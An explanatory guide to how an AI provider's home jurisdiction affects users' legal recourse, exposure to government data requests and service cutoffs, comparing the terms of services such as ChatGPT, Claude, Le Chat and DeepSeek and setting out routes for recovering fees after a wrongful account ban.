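# How an AI provider's jurisdiction affects users' recourse and exposure to state access

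## What jurisdiction over an AI provider means

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and things. An AI provider is the company that supplies an AI service, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, to users, whether or not it built the model or owns the servers. At least one state has jurisdiction over each provider, and usually several do. A provider's home state is the one whose law binds it because the company is registered or headquartered there, or because its controlling owner is there. The provider is domestic to users who live in that state and foreign to everyone else.

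A bookkeeper in Lyon who is choosing between a French and an American AI assistant to sort her clients' tax papers might ask both providers the same three questions. She would want to know whether she can get a remedy if something goes wrong, whether a government can read what she types, and whether she could suddenly lose the service.

Recourse is whatever a user or regulator can obtain and enforce against a provider, such as a refund, damages, deletion of data, a fine or a ban. State access means a government obtaining user data from the provider through a legal order, a secret demand or voluntary disclosure. A cutoff is the loss of a service because a government order or the provider's own policy bars the user, not because of a technical outage.

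The same provider may not be best on every question. The French provider probably does best on recourse, since it has an office and a bank account that a French court can reach. But French police and intelligence services can also reach it more easily. That may not matter to the bookkeeper, but a journalist investigating a French ministry might reasonably prefer the American provider, even though a refund would be harder to get. An order from Washington could also cut off the French company's product if it is built on an American model.

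In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Pablo Chavez (2026) distinguishes the US government's power to cut off a service, through sanctions or export controls, from its power to compel a provider to produce data it holds abroad or to assist surveillance. The US Commerce Department used the first power on Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in June 2026. A service is exposed to a cutoff if it needs American chips, models or updates, and to compelled disclosure if an American company can reach the data. European ownership may therefore remove one exposure but not the other.

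### Grounds on which a state claims power

Under international law, a state may regulate only where there is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, put the test this way in its 2018 summary of US foreign relations law, the Restatement (Fourth). Ryngaert (2021) examines this formulation in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*. The connection is usually territory, nationality, the state's own security, or the shared interest of all states in suppressing certain crimes.

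Territory is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction. A state may make law for people, property and conduct within its borders, so a data centre outside Dublin gives Ireland grounds to regulate its operator. The Restatement, as excerpted in H2O's open legal casebooks, also recognises jurisdiction over conduct that has a substantial effect inside the country.

Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies abroad as well as at home, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987). This is why a provider's home state matters so much. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) write in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that the United States and China rely on nationality and the security ground to compel their companies to hand over data wherever the companies store it.

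Once a company is within a state's power, the state applies a test of control over data to decide how much the company must produce. According to Mondaq's *Data sovereignty*, a Canadian legal commentary, US investigators can serve an order on a US company even if a foreign affiliate holds the data. A court will then ask whether the US company has "custody, control, or possession" of the data, regardless of where it is stored.

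Finally, a state may claim power over a company because the company does business with its residents. This is the ground most likely to help an ordinary user of a foreign service. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply based on where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered, much as the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does for people in Europe. SB 1001 covers communications with people in California. SB 942 covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have over a million monthly users, so a foreign provider with 50,000 customers falls outside it even if half of them live in Los Angeles.

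These grounds overlap, and international law has no settled way of ranking them. According to the 1987 Restatement, customary international law barred a state from regulating unreasonably when another state also had a link to the matter, which meant weighing the interests on each side. The 2018 version dropped that rule and kept reasonableness only as a guide for US courts reading US statutes. Ryngaert worries that American interests will then count for more than foreign ones. He accepts the 2018 position that too few states follow the older rule for it to be custom, and notes that the EU's top court declined to weigh foreign interests in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* competition ruling. He still thinks general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality require some restraint. His argument is respectable, but it gives a provider little protection when one state orders it to disclose a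 file and another forbids it.

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In the CLOUD Act of 2018, Congress did so for data that providers hold abroad.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make laws (jurisdiction to prescribe), to decide cases in its courts (jurisdiction to adjudicate), and to enforce its laws (jurisdiction to enforce). The rules on enforcement are much stricter. A state may write a law that covers a company in another country, but it may not send its police or bailiffs there without that country's consent.

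Enforcing a law against an AI company requires something within reach, such as a bank account, an office, an employee or a data centre. Suppose a company in Tokyo has two million users and no presence in the United States. SB 942 applies to it if Californians can use its product, but collecting a penalty may depend on a Japanese court, or on whether the company wants to keep selling in California badly enough to pay. Richardson and colleagues similarly argue that a legal claim over a data centre becomes actual control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

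The home state rarely has this difficulty, because the directors live there, the main accounts are there, and an official can often get what they want with one order to headquarters. French and EU law may give the bookkeeper in Lyon the same rights against both providers, but a French court can seize far more from one of them.

### The layers of a service

A single AI service usually comes from several companies, each with its own home state. The model developer trains the model and decides who may use it. The contracting entity is the company that the terms name as the user's counterparty, and the one a user would normally sue. The cloud host runs the machines that process the prompts. Subcontractors handle tasks such as payments, customer support or web search, and each sees some of the data. The chip supplier sells the processors and would rarely see user data, though its home state can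 restrict sales.

An AI service can be domestic at one layer and foreign at another. According to OpenAI's (2025) policy on government data requests, most users receive ChatGPT from OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a US company, while users who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland receive it from OpenAI Ireland Limited, which operates under Irish law. If the bookkeeper picks ChatGPT, she gets an Irish contract and an American model, neither of which is domestic for her. A French police officer who wants her chats would normally have to go through a government-to-government channel and Irish legal process, though OpenAI Ireland may sometimes answer a foreign order directly. The Irish contract does not settle whether a US court could order the American company to produce the same chats, since that depends on whether the American company controls them.

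*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes two French cloud operators, S3NS (majority-owned by the French group Thales) and Bleu (a joint venture of French telecom and IT firms). Both run their own clouds under French management, S3NS on Google's technology and Bleu on Microsoft's. The arrangement is meant to put the data with a company that US orders do not bind. It offers less protection against a cutoff of service, because the underlying software still comes from an American supplier. Amazon has a physically separate cloud in Europe that EU residents operate, but Amazon owns it outright through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives narrower legal protection than the French model. They also found that most of the smaller firms around the world that sell "sovereign" AI build on foreign technology.

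Many users have no fully domestic option. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres). Only 132 of these had AI chips, and they were in 33 countries.

Richardson and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare where data centres are with who runs them. They searched 193 countries for data centre projects outside the United States and found 775, in 123 countries, with a reported investment value of $360 billion. They first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each country's "sovereign compute projects", then checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. For each project they recorded the operator's nationality, defining an operator as a company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects publish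 their computing capacity, so they used investment value as a proxy.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

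American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, because their projects were larger. Chinese companies accounted for 5%, most of it inside China; outside China their share was about 1%. One of the paper's headline figures is that foreign operators account for about 53% of investment. This adds the American share to the whole Chinese share, so it counts Chinese firms in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is nearer 49%. Confirmed domestic operators still account for much less.

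The US share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on how much of the 36% of investment with no identified operator belongs to American-run sites. The paper also combines its result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil, which gives a possible American claim over roughly 76% of the total. I trust this figure less than the table, since it treats dollars and computing power as interchangeable. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building, and its focus on "sovereign" projects may have missed ordinary commercial ones. Chinese projects are probably undercounted too.

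Chips are another, separate dependency. Every AI project whose graphics processors the researchers could identify used at least some American-designed ones.

### Where data sits and who must produce it

Providers often respond to concerns about foreign governments by offering data residency, a promise about where they will store or process a customer's data. This may satisfy a local rule that records stay in the country, and it gives the local state a territorial claim over the data. But whether other states can order the provider to produce the data still depends on whether they have power over the companies that control it.

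The Government of Canada warned in a white paper on public cloud services that its stored data may be subject to other countries' laws wherever the hardware is, and that Ottawa might not be notified of a foreign order. A later federal paper, reported by The Canadian Press in *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*, said that even using a Canadian supplier doesn't guarantee protection from foreign law, since a provider must follow the law of every country in which it operates. According to that paper, the government keeps full legal control only if it runs the service itself or uses providers that operate wholly under Canadian jurisdiction.

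heise online's *Not sovereign* covers the French Senate testimony of Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that data from UGAP, the purchasing body for French schools and town halls, would never go to the US government without French consent, and he said under oath that he could not. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

It is unclear how much weight that second answer deserves. The Mondaq commentary likewise finds little or no evidence of foreign access to the documents of government or business users in Canada, and questions whether sovereignty should drive policy at all. But the evidence is incomplete because secrecy orders can keep a customer from learning of a disclosure. Chavez also notes that Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 lists a disclosure of a European customer's business content. Such disclosures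 therefore appear uncommon but no longer hypothetical.

The type of data a government requests also matters. Content data is the prompts and files a user submits and the answers they receive. Non-content data is information about the account and its use, such as names, email addresses, payment details and usage logs. Anthropic uses the same division in its reports on government requests, and explains that under US law a search warrant may demand a user's content, while a subpoena or certain court orders can be enough for basic account information. A subpoena is generally easier to get than a warrant.

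If the bookkeeper encrypts her clients' tax papers, which are content, with a key the provider never holds, an order for the stored files will return only scrambled text. Encryption does not generally hide non-content records, so the company that bills her still has her name, her card details and a record of when she works.

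## Identifying the company and the law behind an AI service

To know which courts and governments can reach an AI provider, a user needs the name of the company behind the service, which is often not the name on the app. It can be found in the opening of the terms of service or under a heading such as "Who we are". One brand may have several versions of its terms, and they may name different companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* name OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the counterparty for UK users, whom its Irish company does not serve. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give consumers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) a contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, but the version for Britain named Anthropic, PBC, the American parent.

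If the terms omit the company's name, it may appear in the privacy notice, an invoice or a report to a regulator. For example, Anthropic identified its Irish company as the EU provider of Claude.ai in a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. If a service gives no legal name in any of these places, users have no identifiable company to sue and should not trust it with sensitive data.

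The next step is to identify the parent company. OpenAI publishes its Irish subsidiary's company number, 737350, which anyone can look up in Ireland's companies register. Annual accounts in such registers usually identify the parent, and companies that sell shares to the public generally list their main subsidiaries in securities filings. Where neither exists, the user can ask the provider in writing. If the provider does not answer, treating its home state as unknown is safer than assuming it is the country in the postal address.

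The governing law and court clauses usually come near the end of the terms, but text after them may override them. OpenAI's European terms apply the law of the user's country and allow either side to go to the user's local courts. For business use, however, an addendum replaces these rules with California law and the San Francisco courts, and caps liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. So if the bookkeeper in Lyon sorts her clients' tax papers in a personal ChatGPT account, her contract is with an Irish company but governed by California law. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid business use, so she would need its commercial terms. If a contract has no governing law clause, the court that hears the case applies its own rules for choosing a law, which for consumers often lead to the law of the place where they live. Even if the contract has one, a court may refuse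 to enforce it against a consumer.

Customers can look for the cloud host and subcontractors in the provider's list of subprocessors, which Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines as entities Anthropic engages to process customers' personal data. Business customers usually get more information here than consumers do. Those who find no list can ask the provider who can suspend the service, where the support engineers with access to customer systems are located, who holds the encryption keys, and whose cloud the service runs on. These are among the questions in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, a checklist from the US law firm Baker Donelson. The firm warns that statements in press releases and sales material create no enforceable obligations, so the answers belong in the contract. A European customer who gets no answer should probably assume the cloud is American, since the firm puts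 EU companies' share of their own cloud market at about 15%.

The last thing to look for is a legal representative, a person or firm that a foreign provider appoints in the user's country or region. EU data law requires many companies with no EU office to appoint one, and the privacy notice should give the representative's address. The representative mainly deals with regulators. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), a representative under the EU's Data Act is liable only for its own duties, so a user can't expect it to pay the provider's debts. If a provider covered by that Act hasn't appointed a representative, the authorities of every member state can act against it. Where local law doesn't require a representative, the user has to write to the head office.

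### The Data Act's disclosure duty

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required some providers to publish part of this information. Article 28 applies to "data processing services", roughly cloud services, with customers in the EU, wherever the provider is established. The provider must state on its website which jurisdiction its computing infrastructure is subject to, and describe in general terms its technical, organisational and contractual safeguards against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. Its contracts must list the web page, so customers can look for the link there.

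These safeguards cover only non-personal data held in the EU, such as machine logs or a price list. Tax papers are full of personal data, for which the bookkeeper has to rely on the GDPR. Article 28 of the Data Act also doesn't specify whether a Dublin data centre controlled by an American company is subject only to Irish jurisdiction or also to American jurisdiction. The software company Kontent.ai states in *Switching between data processing services* that its infrastructure for EU-based customers is under EU jurisdiction, but the customer still has to look up who owns the company.

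It is not settled which AI services the Act covers. The Act defines a data processing service as one that gives customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which they can configure and scale with little help from the provider. The German law firm Heuking (2026) reads this definition as technology-neutral, so it could include AI. In non-binding guidance, the Commission distinguishes customers who use such a service from people who only use a function built on one, such as listening to music.

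*The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, by the Maltese lawyer Gauci (2026), applies the music comparison to AI. A company that pays by the token to use a model through an API (a connection for software) is in effect buying computing, so the Act probably covers that service. It more clearly covers cloud platforms that host models, such as Amazon Bedrock. Someone with an ordinary chat account is paying for answers, so the Act probably doesn't cover that service. Enterprise accounts become more like cloud platforms as they add administrator controls, retention settings and customised models. This seems right at both ends of the range, though the EU's Court of Justice may draw the line between them elsewhere. Custom-built services are exempt from some of the Act's rules on switching provider, but not from Article 28. Trial versions are exempt from Article 28.

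There is little evidence on compliance. Anthropic's September 2025 terms for European consumers include a right to move one's data to another provider, with two months' notice and then 30 days for the transfer. This closely follows Article 25, which suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought the Act might cover even consumer accounts. Yet those terms do not list the web page that Article 28 requires, and OpenAI's European consumer terms include neither the page nor a switching clause. If Gauci is right about chat accounts, neither company has broken the rules for those accounts, and the relevant contracts are those for API and enterprise customers.

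A customer who can't find the page can ask for it and then complain to the Data Act authority in their member state, if it has one. According to *Data Act across the EU* (2026), Latvia had not designated a single supervisor by February 2026 and expected draft rules to reach its cabinet by the end of December.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* explains that it would grade cloud services for public bodies by where the data and staff are, who owns the provider, and how exposed its software supply chain is. These grades would cover most of the questions above in one place, but the European Parliament and Council have to approve the Act first.

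### Six providers' terms compared

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms of six AI services from the position of a consumer in the EU. They chose two from large technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from newer American firms (ChatGPT and Claude) and two from outside the United States (Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name). They started from the links on each service's website and kept a further document only if the provider made it part of the terms. That left 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025, including one from Mistral and seven from OpenAI.

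Four annotators then worked in pairs, with a different pair for each service. The two members of each pair read the service's documents separately and answered 59 questions. They disagreed 86 times, usually because one reader had missed or misread something, and an annotator with experience of legal terms went back through the documents with them to settle each case. Copilot and DeepSeek account for 47 of the disagreements and Le Chat for two. A customer who skims a contract before signing up is likely to miss or misread things too.

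DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the user lived, while the other five providers accepted that the consumer's local law applied. DeepSeek also confined disputes to China, and Mistral confined them to France. Pandit and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's choice-of-law clause is unfair under the EU's 1993 directive on consumer contracts. Unusually, Mistral's terms also banned customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it.

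No provider promised accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. All but Google offered the service "as is", meaning without promises about its quality or fitness for a purpose. Of those five, only DeepSeek did not add that applicable law overrides the disclaimer. All six made users responsible for both inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for outputs.

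These findings alone make the European contracts look somewhat worse than they are, because the study covered only who is responsible for a bad input or output, not the provider's liability in general. In its European terms, OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care and accepts responsibility for loss caused by its own breach. Anthropic accepts unlimited liability for fraud and for death or injury caused by its negligence, and caps most other claims at €100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater.

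The study's analysis ended on 20 November 2025, and Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have since changed some of their documents. A preliminary look suggested that several of the problems remained, but Pandit and colleagues were still reviewing the new versions in March 2026. Small edits can change which contract applies. For example, Anthropic's terms of 28 September 2025 left API keys (the credentials that let software use a model) under its commercial terms, but ten days later Anthropic moved them into the consumer terms for individuals. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* records the terms of 12 services twice a day, so users can compare versions.

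The table applies the first steps of the procedure to two consumers, one in the EU and one in the United States. The Le Chat and DeepSeek entries are based on the terms in the study, which are dated 27 May and 28 April 2025.

| Service | EU resident's contracting entity | Law and courts for the EU resident | US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | Law of the user's country; local courts | OpenAI OpCo, LLC; arbitration clause in the December 2024 terms |
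| Claude | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Irish law and courts, or local law in local courts | Anthropic, PBC, under separate terms |
| Le Chat | Mistral, in France | Local law accepted; disputes in France | Mistral, in France, unless separate US terms apply |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, in China | Chinese law only; disputes in China | DeepSeek, in China; Chinese law only |

A domestic provider doesn't always give its users easier access to a court. ChatGPT is a domestic service for Americans, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) for US users sent disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. EU residents can go to a local court, even though OpenAI's parent company is foreign to them.

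### Resellers, hosts and other sources of confusion

Many mistakes come from looking only at the brand. The company behind a brand can change while the product stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates*, ChatGPT users in the EEA and Switzerland moved from the American company to the Irish one on 15 February 2024, while those in Britain stayed with the American one. How a person signs up also matters. A person who subscribes to Claude through an app store has to follow the store's rules on billing and refunds. If someone signs up with a work email address, OpenAI or Anthropic may link the account to their employer's, and the employer's administrator may then be able to see the chats.

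A reseller adds another company, and often another country. Suppose a firm in Munich sells a contract-drafting assistant that runs on Claude. Its customer has a German counterparty, and probably German law and courts, which helps with recourse. But the prompts still go to whoever runs the model, and the law firm's guide, Heuking's *Anthropic Claude in the Enterprise* (2026), shows how much that can vary for a single model:

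- If the firm buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic processes the data.
- With Claude in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and is the only processor. Amazon says Anthropic has no access to the environment where the model runs, and the firm can choose a region such as Frankfurt.
- With the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, and at launch there was no option to keep data in the EU.
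- With Google's Vertex AI, the location depends on the endpoint, the address to which the software sends its requests. A global endpoint carries no promise about where processing happens.

Amazon and Google are American companies, so none of these routes puts the data beyond the reach of US law. A customer who buys through a cloud company may also still have a contract with the model's developer. Under the terms that Anthropic (2024) set for Bedrock, customers also had an agreement with Anthropic, through its Irish company if they were in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. The Munich firm's customer should therefore ask which of these routes the firm uses and get the answer in writing. The same problem can arise with office software. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is its commitment to process European customers' data in Europe. Heuking reports that it does not cover Anthropic's models in Microsoft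 365 Copilot, which Microsoft switches off by default in Europe.

A company outside China can offer a Chinese model as its own service. DeepSeek, for example, has released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If a hosting company in Lyon runs one on its own machines, the bookkeeper's provider is the hosting company. Her contract is with that company, and French law binds it. DeepSeek never receives her prompts unless the host sends them on, and the terms of its chat service don't apply to her. If she runs the model on her own computer, she has no provider, so there is nobody to ask for a refund. The model's developer still matters for what the model was trained to say or refuse, and for the licence on the weights.

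An app that advertises "DeepSeek" may send every prompt to DeepSeek's own service in China, or it may run a downloaded copy of the model on a rented server in Virginia, which would put the data within reach of American rather than Chinese legal orders. The subprocessor list or the privacy notice should show which. If DeepSeek is missing from a list that seems complete, the app's operator is probably running the model itself or paying another host to do it, and that host is the next company to look up.

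## Recovering a small sum from a provider

Suppose the bookkeeper in Lyon also has a private account with an AI assistant and pays 240 euros for a year in advance. A week later the provider bans her for a violation she did not commit and keeps the money. No lawyer would take the case for that sum, so she has to rely on routes she can use herself. The cheapest ones work about equally well wherever the provider is based. The provider's home state starts to matter once she goes to court, and matters most when she tries to collect on a judgment.

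Her private use matters because EU consumer rules protect people acting outside their trade or profession. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Gruber* (2005) that a buyer with both private and business purposes counts as a consumer only if the business part is negligible. If she had sorted client tax papers in the same account, she would probably lose most of the protections below. She should save the receipt, the ban notice and a copy of the terms before she does anything else, because she may lose access to them along with the account.

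### Appealing to the provider

The first step is the provider's own appeal, which is free. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of bans were appealed, and just over one appeal in ten succeeded. Earlier success rates were lower, at about one in 30 in the second half of 2025 (1,700 of 52,000 appeals) and one in 24 in the second half of 2024 (1,500 of 36,000; Anthropic, 2025).

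The bookkeeper can't work out her own chances from these figures. Anthropic publishes only totals, not broken down by country, reason or whether the user was paying. Many of the 11.4 million accounts may have belonged to spammers or people who opened dozens at a time, who rarely appeal, and a paying customer with a real name and a clean history may do much better than one in ten. The share of successful appeals is also not the share of wrongful bans, because nobody reviewed the other 11 million. The recent rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them. The figures also don't show how long an appeal took or whether anyone got a refund.

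Whether a banned user is owed a refund depends on why the provider ended the contract. Under Anthropic's European terms, a subscriber banned for a material breach gets nothing back, but if Anthropic ends a subscription without a breach, it must give 30 days' notice and refund the unused part. A user who did nothing wrong can argue that the second rule applies to her, even if Anthropic believed otherwise when it banned her. OpenAI promises European users that it will act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, so a judge can test whether it did. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms also helps, because its list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a seller end the contract and keep payment for services it has not yet supplied.

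She has a simpler option because the ban came within 14 days of her purchase. Both companies let European consumers cancel a new subscription within 14 days without giving a reason, and refund the unused part. British users of Claude have the same 14 days but, under Anthropic's UK terms, lose the refund once they start using the service. Anthropic's terms for the rest of the world give residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan seven days but give Americans no such period, although the company is American.

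### App stores, card issuers and consumer bodies

A user who bought the subscription through Apple or Google has to ask the store for the refund. According to *how to get an openai refund*, a guide by the payment-dispute company Chargeback, the user signs in to Apple's problem-reporting page, requests a refund, selects the subscription and gives a reason, and Apple decides within 24 to 48 hours. Google has a similar form in the Play Store's purchase history.

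If she paid the provider by card, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, in which the bank reclaims the money from the provider's bank under the card network's rules. Her claim would be that the provider did not deliver the service. The networks usually allow about 120 days to file, and for services they often count from the date the provider should have delivered. The provider can contest the claim, so the ban notice and the appeal correspondence are important evidence. It may also refuse to deal with her again, but that matters little if it has already banned her.

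Users in the United States and the UK who paid by credit card may have a legal right to recover the money through the card issuer. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets cardholders dispute a charge for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but they must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This excludes most people whom a provider bans late in a prepaid year. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the credit card company liable alongside the seller when an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so it covers a £240 annual plan but not a £20 monthly one. The House of Lords held in 2007 that the section covers purchases abroad, so a British user can claim against a British bank for a breach of contract by a company in California or Hangzhou.

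All of these routes avoid jurisdiction questions because the money comes back through a company that already deals with the customer at home. They are the best ones to try against a foreign provider, and a user who is nervous about using one can prepare by paying with a credit card.

The help consumer bodies can give depends more on where the company is. Consumers in the EU can ask their national European Consumer Centre, free of charge, to contact a trader in another member state, but the network has no counterpart in China or the United States to pass the complaint to. OpenAI's European terms still direct customers to the European Commission's online dispute settlement platform, which the Commission closed on 20 July 2025. Customers can still go directly to a national settlement body, though the company may be free to decline to take part.

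The Digital Services Act adds another out-of-court route for some bans. Certified bodies can review an online platform's decision to suspend a user, who pays little or nothing, but their decisions do not bind the platform. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai, so a ban over something typed in a private chat may well fall outside it. A body that finds the ban unjustified can recommend reopening the account but cannot award the 240 euros. If she mainly wants her chats back, a request under data protection law is the better option.

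### Small claims in the United States

For an American user, the contract determines where a claim is heard. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe and Britain, in force since 1 January 2026, require arbitration. The user first sends a notice through OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* form, and the two sides then have 60 days to settle. If they fail, either can start a case with National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company. One arbitrator hears the case, by video if possible. Users give up the right to a jury trial and the right to join a class action. If the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50.

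A user can avoid arbitration in two ways. The first is to opt out within 30 days of opening the account or of an update to the arbitration terms taking effect, which is free and takes a few minutes. The second is to bring an individual claim in small-claims court, which also avoids the 60-day stage. Small-claims court is the sensible choice for $240. But OpenAI also requires users to bring other claims in San Francisco, and it is unclear from its terms whether this includes small claims. A user in Ohio could file locally and see whether the company objects.

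Anthropic's terms for American users have no arbitration clause and require all disputes to go to the state or federal courts in San Francisco. In the state court's small-claims division, individuals can claim up to $12,500, the filing fee for a claim under $1,500 is $30, and neither side may bring a lawyer to the hearing. This is convenient for someone in Oakland, but for someone in Maine a flight would cost more than the claim is worth, so they would need the court to allow a remote hearing.

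Both companies cap their liability. OpenAI's limit is the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous 12 months, so it always covers a prepaid year. Anthropic counts only the previous six months. If it bans a user just after the sixth month of a prepaid $240 year, she has paid nothing in that period, so the cap is $100. Almost $120 of service remains unused, so the cap leaves her at most $20 short. The caps reduce claims for lost work or missed deadlines far more, and both companies also exclude indirect losses. Some states limit such clauses, and injury claims involve different questions.

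An arbitration clause binds users only if they had fair notice of it. In October 2026 a California judge refused to send a customer of SuperGrok, the paid version of xAI's chatbot, to arbitration because xAI had not shown him its terms clearly enough, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the cancellation process challenged in the proposed class action broke consumer law.

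A class action can also recover sums too small to pursue alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* describes one that Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., filed in June 2026. He alleges that plans advertised as giving five and 20 times the usual usage delivered much less, and he wants refunds for subscribers. On 6 November a magistrate judge dismissed part of the case but let the rest proceed, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The ruling is early, and nobody has been paid. An OpenAI customer who had not opted out would probably have had to bring the same complaint alone.

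A claimant must also serve the company, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law accepts. An email to customer support normally doesn't count. American companies appoint a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for them, and each state lists these agents in its business register. On a page about civil requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) names its agent as CT Corporation System, with an office in Glendale, California. The same agent would ordinarily accept the papers for a lawsuit, but a claimant should check the register first. The claim must name the contracting entity, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, not "ChatGPT".

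### Suing at home in the EU

The bookkeeper has a stronger position on where to sue. Under the EU's Brussels I Regulation, a consumer may sue a business in the courts of the place where she lives, wherever the business is domiciled, if it trades in her country or directs its trade there. A website that is merely accessible in France is not enough, but prices in euros, a French-language version and advertising to French customers are all signs that the company is targeting France. A contract signed before the dispute can add courts where she may sue, but it cannot take this right away.

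A court in Lyon can hear a claim against an Irish, American or Chinese provider. A consumer in Madrid can sue Mistral at home, although its terms confine disputes to France. Under the regulation, consumers may choose the French courts, but Mistral cannot insist on them, and if Mistral sues a consumer it must normally do so where she lives. This contradicts a passing suggestion by Pandit and colleagues that EU law lets Mistral use the French courts for all EU consumers.

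The 1993 directive on unfair terms separately leads to the same result. In *Océano Grupo* (2000) the Court of Justice held that a clause requiring consumers to litigate in the seller's home town was unfair if the parties had not individually negotiated it, and that a national judge may reject such a clause even if the consumer does not object to it. The directive also lists forced arbitration among the terms that may be unfair, so an American-style arbitration clause would give a provider little protection in Lyon.

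If the defendant is in another member state, she can use the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers cross-border claims up to €5,000 everywhere in the EU except Denmark. She fills in a standard form, attaches her evidence and sends it to her local court. The defendant has 30 days to reply. The court normally decides without a hearing, and neither side needs a lawyer. Fees vary by country. Ireland charges €25, while Germany charges about €120 on a claim of €240, a fee the loser ultimately pays.

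The procedure is available only if at least one party is based in a member state other than the court's. The bookkeeper could use it against OpenAI Ireland or Anthropic Ireland, but not against a French company. She also couldn't use it against an American or Chinese company, because she would be the only party based in the EU and she lives in the court's country. In those cases she would use the ordinary French procedure for small claims. For a sum like hers, French law generally requires an attempt at conciliation first, and court conciliators don't charge.

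### Britain and Brazil

British consumers kept much the same right after Brexit under the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982, which lets them sue a business in their home courts wherever it is domiciled. In England a claim of £240 costs £35 to file, plus about £27 if there is a hearing. Under the Arbitration Act 1996 an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer who claims £5,000 or less. Anthropic accepts the jurisdiction of the UK courts in its British terms and tells users that they may claim for breach of contract if it bans them in breach of those terms. But Britons contract with the American parent company, and the courts' online claim service takes only claims against defendants with an address in England or Wales, so the claimant has to file on paper and arrange for the claim to be served abroad.

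Brazil goes further in helping consumers find someone to sue. Its consumer code lets people sue where they live, and its small-claims courts charge nothing at first instance and require no lawyer for smaller claims. In a case about fraud committed through an app, a small-claims judge of the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo in Mirassol held that making a consumer sue a foreign company with no direct representation in Brazil would be an unreasonable burden, so the Brazilian company in the same group had to answer for the foreign one. Another small-claims judge of the same court, in Santa Adélia, found a provider at fault because it gave a lawyer no workable way to regain his account, even though he could be identified through his professional email address. Neither case involved an AI company, and other Brazilian judges need not follow them. But the reasoning would fit a banned chatbot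 user, at least if the provider's group has a company in Brazil, whereas Anthropic's terms would send that user to San Francisco to sue.

### From a judgment to the money

A judgment is only an order to pay. Large companies often pay small judgments because resisting costs more, and many would refund 240 euros as soon as the court papers arrived. If the company doesn't pay, the winner has to find assets that belong to the company named in the judgment and have a bailiff or a court seize them. A British user who wins against OpenAI OpCo cannot have a British subsidiary's assets seized, because the subsidiary is a separate company that owes her nothing.

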